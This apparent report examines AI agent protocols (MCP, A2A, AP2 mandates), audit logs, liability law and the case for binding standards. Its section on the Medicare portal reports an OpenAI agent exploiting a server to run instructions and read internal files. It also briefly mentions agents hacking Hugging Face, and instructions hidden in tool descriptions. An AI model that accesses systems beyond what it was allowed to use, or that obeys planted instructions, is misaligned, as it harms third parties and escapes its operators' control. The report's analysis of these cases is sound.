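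Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also found that OAuth has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors as a token passes through several exchanges, so one company's server may drop names that another company's server relies on. Their draft offers six ways to handle the chain, which differ partly in how much of it each party discloses. A travel company may not want every payment processor to learn which agents it uses, but an investigator may later need those names.

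None of these IETF proposals for authorizing AI agents is a finished standard. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a July draft, divides agent identity, evidence of the user's consent and multi-step delegation among separate specifications. An IETF working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as the basis of a new document. *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, which would have named the specific agent when a user grants access, has expired.

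### Signing the limit

Payments are further along than delegation in general. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and how it may pay. Google developed AP2 and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on agent payments.

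When the customer will not be present for the purchase, the process has five steps:

1. The travel agent drafts an "open" mandate with constraints, such as a total of no more than €300, and includes its own public key so that no other agent can use the mandate.
2. The customer sees the constraints on a trusted screen and approves them. The screen must run ordinary software, with no language model involved.
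3. The airline signs the checkout, which states what it is selling and for how much.
4. The travel agent signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout. The mandate contains a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the checkout.
5. The airline checks the hash and every constraint, and the company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this, even if a language model does the rest of their work.

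If the mandate sets a total of €300, the airline has to reject the €320 checkout. How the airline interprets the customer's sentence no longer matters, because it receives the limit as a number. AP2 has a standard field for this limit, which A2A and MCP lack.

If a dispute arises anyway, an investigator can recompute the hashes and match the mandates to the receipts. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says these records should show what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. If the airline accepted €320 against a €300 mandate, the airline is at fault. If the customer signed a mandate for €350, the airline is not at fault, and the dispute is between the customer and the travel company.

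That second argument may be the more common one, and the mandate can make it harder for the customer to win. The travel agent interprets the customer's request before drafting the mandate, and AP2 leaves that interpretation to the agent's maker. If the agent takes "a bag" to mean a cabin bag and the customer approves the screen in a hurry, the travel company holds a signed record that the customer asked for a cabin bag. The customer's original wording would have shown the ambiguity, but the mandate doesn't have to include it.

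AP2 also leaves some steps uncovered. It excludes cases where one shopping agent hands a mandate to another, which is where a delegation chain becomes hard to follow. It forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for a second checkout unless the first has failed, but an airline cannot tell from its own booking whether the agent has just bought a seat elsewhere. The company holding the card details is better placed to notice because the payments pass through it. AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep the records, how to retrieve them and how to resolve disputes. A mandate also covers only purchases, so it would not have helped the job applicants whose details the messaging agent emailed to an outside address.

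### Joining the logs together

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that most logs record isolated events, while an audit has to link the user's intention, the delegation, the authorization and the action. In the booking, the travel company's log would show a completed task and the payment company's log a charge of €320. Without a shared reference, someone would have to match the two entries by time and amount.

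The July revision of MCP helps by including standard fields for trace context, identifiers that let operators follow one job through several systems, as *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* explains. However, a company can still edit its own log. Zou and colleagues propose that each agent sign its entries with a key it cannot itself access, and that each entry include a code derived from the one before, so that deleting an entry breaks the sequence. A company that controls the computer could still run the agent outside the logging system.

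A dispute also depends on every party having kept its part. If the customer's device, the travel company, the airline and the payment company each have a usable record in 90% of cases, and the gaps are independent, the chance of a complete set is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

About a third of disputes would then have a piece missing. The 90% figure is invented, but longer chains make the problem worse whatever the number.

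### The June 2026 gap analysis

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of what agent protocols offer for governance. Kang and Diponegoro checked five protocols, as they stood in June, for six functions: group membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalating decisions to a human, and audit. The protocols were MCP; A2A; ACP, which IBM developed; ANP, which routes messages between agents; and ERC-8004, a draft for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

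No protocol fully supported any function. Of the 30 combinations of protocol and function, six were rated "partial" and 24 "absent". No protocol even partially supported voting, preserving dissent or escalation. Only MCP and ERC-8004 partially supported audit, which Kang and Diponegoro attributed to the underlying technology because neither protocol defines a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct a decision.

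MCP's rating rested on the November 2025 revision, in which a session kept the state of a connection and tool calls returned structured results. Model Context Protocol lists the removal of sessions among the July revision's major changes, so only the structured results remain from that basis. The July revision also adds trace identifiers, but Kang and Diponegoro rated A2A's audit support "absent" even though an official extension adds similar identifiers, so by their standard the identifiers would not justify a "partial" for MCP. The two ratings were already hard to reconcile, because A2A's tasks also have a recorded state and history. "Absent" for both now looks more consistent, at least for an audit log that reveals tampering.

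The choice of functions is more doubtful than the ratings. Kang and Diponegoro derived the functions from theories of collective decision-making, including the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. Their example is five agents deciding together whether a system's design meets compliance rules. That is a real use, but the flight booking involves no voting. The customer needs proof of identity, delegated authority with limits, and a way to get the money back. The six functions don't include delegated authority, and Kang and Diponegoro deliberately left out payment because they consider it part of a different layer.

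Their definition of escalation is also too narrow for the booking. MCP lets a server ask the user for input, but they did not count this because it is not a rule for sending a group's decision to a person in charge. Asking the customer "Does €300 include the suitcase?" would have prevented the dispute. Both MCP and A2A can carry that question, but neither requires an agent to ask it.

They acknowledge that their taxonomy reflects Western organisational theory, that "partial" is a matter of judgement, and that companies can build governance on top of a protocol that lacks it. AP2, an extension for A2A and MCP, is an example. Their finding that the protocols have no common audit log is solid and matters here. The zeros for voting have little bearing on accountability for delegated work.

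### The Medicare portal

An incident in 2026 tested how much of this evidence investigators can recover when no protocol supplies it. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

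OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

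The Australian government says the agent hacked the portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Others doubted that it had needed to hack anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code showed the site itself directing visitors to a guest service that required no login. When that article was published, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

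OpenAI's email partly supports both accounts. The agent needed no account or password, as the archived code suggests. But the email also says the agent made the server carry out instructions, which let it read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. Services Australia's security staff later confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This goes well beyond following a link, though the summary comes from the company whose agent did it. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

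OpenAI could identify the agent, its task and much of what it did because one company had built the agent, run it and kept the records. It is not publicly clear what limits the agent was under, or whether it had any reason to recognise them at the portal. Services Australia also contributed to the failure, since its portal let an anonymous visitor do this, but that does not make the agency responsible for the agent's conduct.

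Outsiders had to work much harder to identify other agents. Researchers linked a group of agents that had been posting on a German wiki to OpenAI by the style of their names, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud and internet addresses that OpenAI owns, according to TechSpot. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, then gave the researchers' data to his own agent and had it search other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that an online group he belongs to says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Anybody can imitate a name or a phrase, so the company's own addresses are the strongest of these clues. A signed identity would make this tracing unnecessary, but only for agents whose operators make them present it.

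OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of Australia's parliament in October and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Legal responsibility is less settled. In another incident, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) noted that hacking a company is a felony when a human does it, but that the law is unclear on whether the agents count as an extension of OpenAI.

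### What the law asks when a part comes from someone else

Civil law has gone further than criminal law on this. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision binds no other court, and it concerned one company's chatbot and that company's own customer. The chain in the €320 booking includes companies that have no contract with the customer.

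Product liability law can reach companies whose agents fail together. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from the maker of either. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. An agent's maker could therefore not ignore the tools its customers are likely to use.

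Under the directive, a component maker is liable only if the component was integrated into the product within the main manufacturer's control, which includes connections the manufacturer consented to. It is unsettled whether publishing an agent that accepts any MCP server amounts to consent. The directive also compensates only death, injury, and damage to private property and data, so it does not cover the customer's €20. The customer would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

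American courts often follow a narrower principle for components. The maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in the integration that caused the product's defect. It is not liable merely because someone else built a sound part into a dangerous product. This principle would help a payment company that only publishes a tool more than it would help Shield AI, which spent months helping to put its software on Anduril's jet.

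The EU AI Act regulates safety before harm occurs and does not provide for damages. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 25 requires the provider and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

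A written agreement suits a recruitment firm that chooses its suppliers, but it is hard to arrange when an agent finds a new tool in a registry and calls it within seconds. Firms may therefore limit high-risk agents to an approved list, as the Air Force did for its jets. A flight-booking agent would not normally be high-risk, so the Act would let its maker connect it to tools from suppliers with whom the maker has no agreement. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

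### Should following a standard reduce liability?

Companies would have a strong incentive to adopt a protocol if conformance reduced their liability. A small firm cannot inspect every agent that might contact it. If it could be liable for those agents' mistakes, it might accept only agents from large companies it had contracts with, and an open protocol would lose much of its purpose. The Supreme Court used a related argument in Boyle, reasoning that contractors facing liability would refuse government work or charge more for it. Conformance is also easy to prove, which shortens disputes.

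The case against starts from what an interface standard leaves out. Suppose a change to an agent's internal design would cost its maker €50,000 a year and prevent 5,000 overcharges of €20 each:

5,000 × €20 = €100,000

The change is worth making because it costs the maker €50,000 and prevents €100,000 in losses to its customers, but a maker with a legal shield saves money by doing nothing. Outsiders cannot see the design and so cannot demand the change, so the threat of damages is one of the few pressures on the maker. A shield for correct formatting would have covered the makers of all the tools that Afsar examined from the MCP registry, including those who gave no warning about what their tools could delete.

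Courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own standard of care. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

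A narrower protection that covered only the risk the rule addresses would meet most of both sides' concerns. An airline that checked a signed mandate correctly could rely on it when a customer disputes the price. It would not be protected if its agent then issued a ticket for the wrong day, or if the airline knew that its own screens misled people into approving the wrong bag. The narrower protection would also give companies a reason to adopt the parts of a protocol that produce evidence, which are mostly optional today.

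## Who could make an agent interface standard bind?

In the dispute over €320, the signed mandate would have helped only if the travel company, the airline and the company holding the card details had all adopted the same optional extension. Nobody can currently order them to. Four mechanisms have pushed defence suppliers towards an interface standard. A dominant customer such as the Pentagon can refuse to buy anything else, and states can ratify an agreement and write it into their contracts. The right to sell can depend on a mark, like the interchangeability symbol on NATO's ammunition, and a government with rights in interface data can let competitors connect. Each mechanism has a rough equivalent for AI agents, but different organisations control them and most are weaker.

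### The foundation behind MCP and A2A

Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which set it up as a separate project that June (Linux Foundation, 2025). On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

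The foundation does not write either protocol. Its board controls the budget, recruits members and admits projects, while each project sets its own technical direction, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when MCP joined. Anyone can propose a change to MCP. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the others. MCP reserves no seats for companies, and maintainers serve as individuals with no term limit, though some work for firms with a large stake in the result. Clare Liguori, who became a core maintainer in April 2026, is an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

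Clear rules are easier to write under this arrangement than they were for Link 16, where each service had to accept the text and the drafters left disputed passages vague. A lead maintainer can choose one reading, but a company that dislikes the choice never agreed to be bound by it.

The foundation has little legal hold over such a company. MCP's specification is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. The licence prevents the problem feared with weapons, where a contractor keeps an interface to itself, but it also means nobody can take the protocol away from a firm that implements it badly. The Linux Foundation does control the name, through its trademark rules.

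### What the official tests check

MCP's maintainers run a common conformance suite on the official software kits that developers use to build clients and servers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets out three tiers. A tier 1 kit must pass every applicable test and support new features before each revision comes out. A tier 2 kit must pass 80% and has six months to add new features, while tier 3 has no minimum. If a kit in the top two tiers keeps failing for four weeks, the group in charge may move it down.

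The PHP kit shows what a low grade means. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* records that an audit in August 2026 put it in tier 3. Used to build servers, the kit passed all 67 tests. Used to build clients, it passed 10 of 50, and 38 of the 40 failures involved authorization. Pooling the two scores would have hidden the problem:

(67 + 10) / (67 + 50) ≈ 66%

The kit's developers had already listed these failures publicly. The suite exposes such weaknesses, but the only penalty is the label, and anyone can still build a product with the kit.

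The maintainers also require a conformance test before a change to MCP's observable behaviour can become final, under a policy described by Model Context Protocol. A file must list a test for each "must" and "should", or give a reason for not testing it. Writing a test forces the drafter to choose one reading of a rule. According to the policy, earlier tests had sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant kits disagreed. A similar test for Link 16 would have had to specify whether an aircraft checks in.

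The policy exempts from testing anything another party cannot detect from messages, connections or similar outward signs, such as what a client displays to its user or how a product works internally. The rule that clients store tokens securely would therefore need no test, nor would the recommendation that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it.

A2A has testing tools for developers but no comparable consequence for a product that fails. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the A2A Inspector, which shows an agent's raw messages next to a validation report, and the Integration Testing Kit, which the project runs against its own software development kits. An earlier test suite, the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, separates mandatory from optional requirements and selects its tests partly by what the Agent Card declares.

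The official MCP Registry is a public list of servers, and a listing does not certify quality. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry checks that publishers control the names they register but leaves security scanning of the code to others. Its moderators remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work at all, but not servers that merely have bugs or security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A2A has no standard registry.

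The only official MCP certification so far is for people. The Agentic AI Foundation launched it on 14 September 2026. According to the foundation's *Introducing the MCPA*, it is a two-hour, beginner-level, multiple-choice exam, and the certificate lasts two years. The certificate may help an employer choose a developer, but it is not evidence about the software that developer writes.

The Linux Foundation already has a stronger scheme for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. A vendor must pass a public set of tests, and keep passing them for newer versions, before it may use "Kubernetes" in its product's name. A similar scheme could work for MCP, whose name now matters to customers. The foundation could then withdraw the name, much as NATO can withdraw its symbol, but only for breaches of rules that it can test.

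### Buyers and platform owners

The US Air Force could insist on A-GRA because it is the main customer for uncrewed combat jets. No buyer has that position in the market for AI agents, and governments that buy agents have been cautious.

Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial intelligence integration protocols standard* warns agencies against early adoption until they have dealt with the security risks, then says they should choose one of five protocols according to their needs. The five do different jobs, so one agency could choose A2A and another Agent.json, which describes how a model can use an existing web service. Both would follow the standard, but they couldn't connect their systems. One of the five, IBM's ACP, merged into A2A in August 2025. The standard doesn't name versions or ask suppliers to pass a test, so it is more a shortlist than a requirement agencies could enforce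 in a contract.

Even a strict purchasing rule would apply only to what the government buys. It would have had no effect on the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal, because the government was not its customer.

Cloud and phone companies have power closer to that of a dominant buyer, since they can refuse to run or connect an agent. Huawei has chosen A2A as the protocol between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. An app maker that wants Celia to send it tasks has a good reason to adopt A2A too. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way, and its users can start messages and calls through Celia.

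AWS requires the A2A agents it hosts to listen on a particular port and to be packaged for ARM64, a type of processor. The processor rule concerns how a maker builds the software, and A2A has no such rule. A company that wants its customers on one platform can therefore add design requirements to an open interface standard, and enforce them because agents that don't comply won't run there. These requirements apply only on that platform, however, and a rival platform may have different ones.

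### Governments and standards bodies

The American government has so far tried to coordinate companies without binding them. On 17 February 2026 the national standards institute, NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the initiative's three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST worries that without interoperability developers will face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

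NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its guidance, but its documents become binding when others require them, as federal agencies do with the FIPS standard for cryptographic modules. Purchasing rules could make an interoperability profile for agents binding in the same way. The website Meta Intelligence says that NIST plans to publish such a profile in the last quarter of 2026, with MCP and A2A as its baselines. NIST's announcement doesn't mention one, and none appears to have come out by early December. NIST staff have been writing about identity instead, most recently in a 27 October blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

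Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs responded to NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative by saying that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and calling for continuous testing and simulated attacks (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

The IETF, where engineers are drafting the rules on delegation, has even less power over companies. It publishes specifications that anyone may use, and it does not certify products or penalise those that deviate. Its standards have shaped the internet because network operators and browser makers needed to connect to each other. If the drafts on agent authorization become standards, they will bind a travel company only through a contract, a law or a platform that refuses to connect without them.

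The European Union can go further, and has done so with hardware. Since December 2024 it has required new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port. An inspector can verify compliance by looking at the phone. To enforce an agent protocol, authorities would have to retest the software after each update, and no EU law requires such a protocol.

Two existing EU laws are relevant to agent interfaces. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, which gives companies a reason to follow a voluntary standard. Those standards cover areas such as risk management and record-keeping in high-risk systems, so they could reward good audit logs but would not settle how two agents exchange messages. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to let other companies' products work with the same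 phone features as their own. It could open an assistant to competing agents without anyone choosing a protocol for them.

American law also limits a company's control over its interfaces. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google made fair use of Oracle's code when it copied the part of Java that programmers call by name. The ruling lets rivals imitate some interfaces, but it does not require an owner to document them or give another company's agent access.

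### Why a protocol can spread without being followed

MCP spread without any of these levers. In December 2025 it had 10,000 active servers, and its main software kits had about 97 million downloads a month. By July 2026 the downloads had grown about fivefold. Economists call the mechanism a network effect, meaning that MCP becomes more useful as more people use it, because each new server gives every client another tool and each new client gives every server more customers.

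MCP has 10,000 servers. If a better protocol appeared with 500, a client that switched to it could connect to 95% fewer servers. The client's maker could support both protocols, but would then have to maintain two sets of code. This can keep companies on a protocol that most of them would like to leave, because none wants to move first. Link 16 has lasted partly for this reason.

Such pressure affects which protocol companies choose much more than how carefully they follow it. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, describes the survey that found only ten compliant cards among 65 organisations. Lane, who runs API Evangelist, checked the websites of companies in a catalogue of software interfaces, and 20,185 responded. Of the other 55 cards, 14 had only minor faults and 41, including those of well-known companies such as Cloudflare, broke a basic rule of structure.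 Fifteen of the 65 cards were at an address that A2A had since abandoned, where a current client would never look.

The count of 41 is probably too high. Lane marked some cards down for the field supportedInterfaces, but Ghumare lists that field among the changes in version 1.0, so some of the "failures" may be correct under the current version. A specialist building a public catalogue could mix up two versions, which suggests that ordinary developers get little help.

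Client makers have an incentive to be lenient. A client that accepts only perfect cards could use ten of Lane's 65, and one that tolerates minor faults could use 24. A client that guesses how to handle the rest might reach nearly all of them. Its maker gains partners, and the companies with faulty cards lose their reason to repair them. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, warned in 2023 that software that quietly tolerates errors can make them permanent and eventually force newcomers to copy them to connect.

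Companies also use parts of a protocol for other purposes. Several of the ten good cards point to MCP servers. Lane says this is because companies want a standard place to describe what their software offers and do not much care whether other agents then contact it over A2A. Counting cards would still include these companies as A2A users.

### Standardising now or waiting

One argument for acting now is that doing without a standard creates extra work. The Agentic AI Foundation says that engineers in finance and supply chains had to write custom code for each pairing of agents before A2A. Another argument is that protocols are easier to merge while few products depend on them, as IBM's ACP did with A2A, than rules are to remove after decades of use, as with Link 16.

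Security adds a stronger argument, because some protections work only when everyone in a transaction has adopted them. The flight booking needs a usable mandate from the customer's device, the travel company, the airline and the payment company. If half of each group adopted mandates, independently of the others, the share of bookings with complete protection would be:

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

A company that had adopted mandates would do a little better, because only the other three would have to match it. But it would have paid the full cost of adoption and been completely protected in only one of its bookings out of eight. Companies may sensibly wait for each other then, and a government or a card network could end the wait by setting a common date.

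One argument for waiting is that the protocols are still changing a lot. MCP's July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and sessions, 20 months after the protocol's launch. Had a 2025 law required companies to follow MCP as it then stood, they would have had to keep both. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, broke every program written to read the previous version's messages. Its official JavaScript kit was not ready until 22 July, so a rule requiring the newest version would have put JavaScript developers in breach for four months through no fault of their own.

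In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that it is easy to standardise how an agent reaches a tool, but that trust is harder because servers vary in quality and permission systems are inconsistent. Most of them work at Microsoft, one of the foundation's backers, so they have no obvious reason to talk the protocols down. Nobody has settled how to validate Agent Cards at scale, or how to diagnose a failure when the task's status reveals too little. They also note that A2A hides what happens inside an agent, which makes companies willing to use it but makes it harder to verify what agents do and assign liability.

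Most of the evidence for waiting concerns formats and connections, while most of the urgency concerns identity and authority. A regulator could set rules for identity and authority and leave formats and connections open to change. For instance, it could require every payment request from an agent to carry a limit the customer has signed, and leave the encoding to the maintainers. This would be a performance requirement on the interface, much like the wording Congress adopted for weapons in 2025. The requirement would still work after the next revision of MCP, but each company could encode the limit differently, so somebody would have to write code to read all the encodings.

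### Letting AI write the adapters

AI models can now write much of that code, and some researchers have asked whether common protocols are still necessary. At minimum, each service would have to publish a machine-readable description of its interface. To connect two services, a model would read both descriptions and write the translator. With STITCHES, DARPA's translation tools, an engineer still had to specify which fields correspond.

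Samuele Marro, Michael Wooldridge and other researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, proposed a system called Agora in 2024. Wooldridge had objected in 1998 that nobody could test an agent against FIPA's definitions. Agora lets agents agree on meanings as they communicate instead of defining them in advance. Two agents that have never met begin in ordinary language, with a model interpreting each message. If they keep having the same kind of exchange, one of them writes a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and their meanings. Once both accept it, each has its model write a short program that follows the document, and later messages no longer need a model. If the program fails, the agents go back to ordinary language. Each message includes a hash identifying the document it follows, so other agents can find and reuse that document.

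Whether this saves money depends on the number of messages. If interpreting a message with a model costs 2 cents, and agreeing on a document and writing the programs costs 50 cents, the programs are cheaper after 25 messages. In the researchers' simulation of 100 agents, Agora cost roughly a fifth as much as using ordinary language throughout. The agents were cooperative and the tasks were simple, such as asking for the weather, so the result is good evidence about cost but little evidence about disputes or attacks.

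In 2025 Rodrigo Falcão and colleagues tested such adapters by asking 13 openly available models to convert farm data from one system's format to another's. The best model was right almost every time when only names and structure differed. When the units also changed, every model that converted the data directly failed, but the best model succeeded about three times in four by writing a conversion program. Models have improved greatly since, and a frontier model would be unlikely to fail at the arithmetic today, but no model can recover a meaning that neither system's description states.

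Success also depended on the quality of the descriptions in a 2025 study of AutoMCP, a program that turns a web service's published description into an MCP server. Meriem Mastouri and colleagues ran it on 50 real services. About three quarters of the sampled tool calls worked at once, and the rest failed because of gaps and errors in the descriptions. After the researchers corrected an average of 19 lines per service, 99.9% of the calls worked. AutoMCP applies fixed rules and does not use a language model, so a model's mistakes in building the servers cannot explain the failures. A rule that required companies to publish their interfaces would achieve little if nobody checked that the descriptions were correct.

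Marro and the Oxford researcher Philip Torr argued in 2025 that AI adapters will weaken companies that keep customers by refusing to connect to other services, because an agent can translate between formats and even operate a website built for people. They also expect new security risks. An attacker can hide instructions in a published description because a model reads its text, as with poisoned tool descriptions.

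Adapters that are easy to build would make it easier to leave MCP, which would help a better protocol replace it, but they would also make it easier to deviate from a standard. A model could probably read most of Lane's faulty Agent Cards, so their publishers would have even less reason to correct them, and the shared format would matter less each year.

The loss would fall mainly on whoever has to check the messages from outside. To enforce a €300 limit, a gateway has to read the total from the right field. With one payment protocol, its owner has to identify that field only once. If each pair of companies has a private format, the gateway needs an adapter for each format, and an error in any adapter could let through a payment over the limit. Agora's documents would help if agents had to publish them and the gateway could refuse any message whose document it did not have. It would be harder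 to restore clear responsibility for errors. Everyone can read a committee's faulty definition of "total price", but if a model misreads two companies' descriptions, each company can blame the other's wording or the model.

A regulator that chose this route could still test compliance without looking inside any product. It could give a company's published files to an outside team that has no other contact with the company, have the team's models write an adapter, and then use the adapter to try to make a booking, change it, cancel it and get the refund. If adapters written by several models all failed at the same step, the fault would most likely be in the files.
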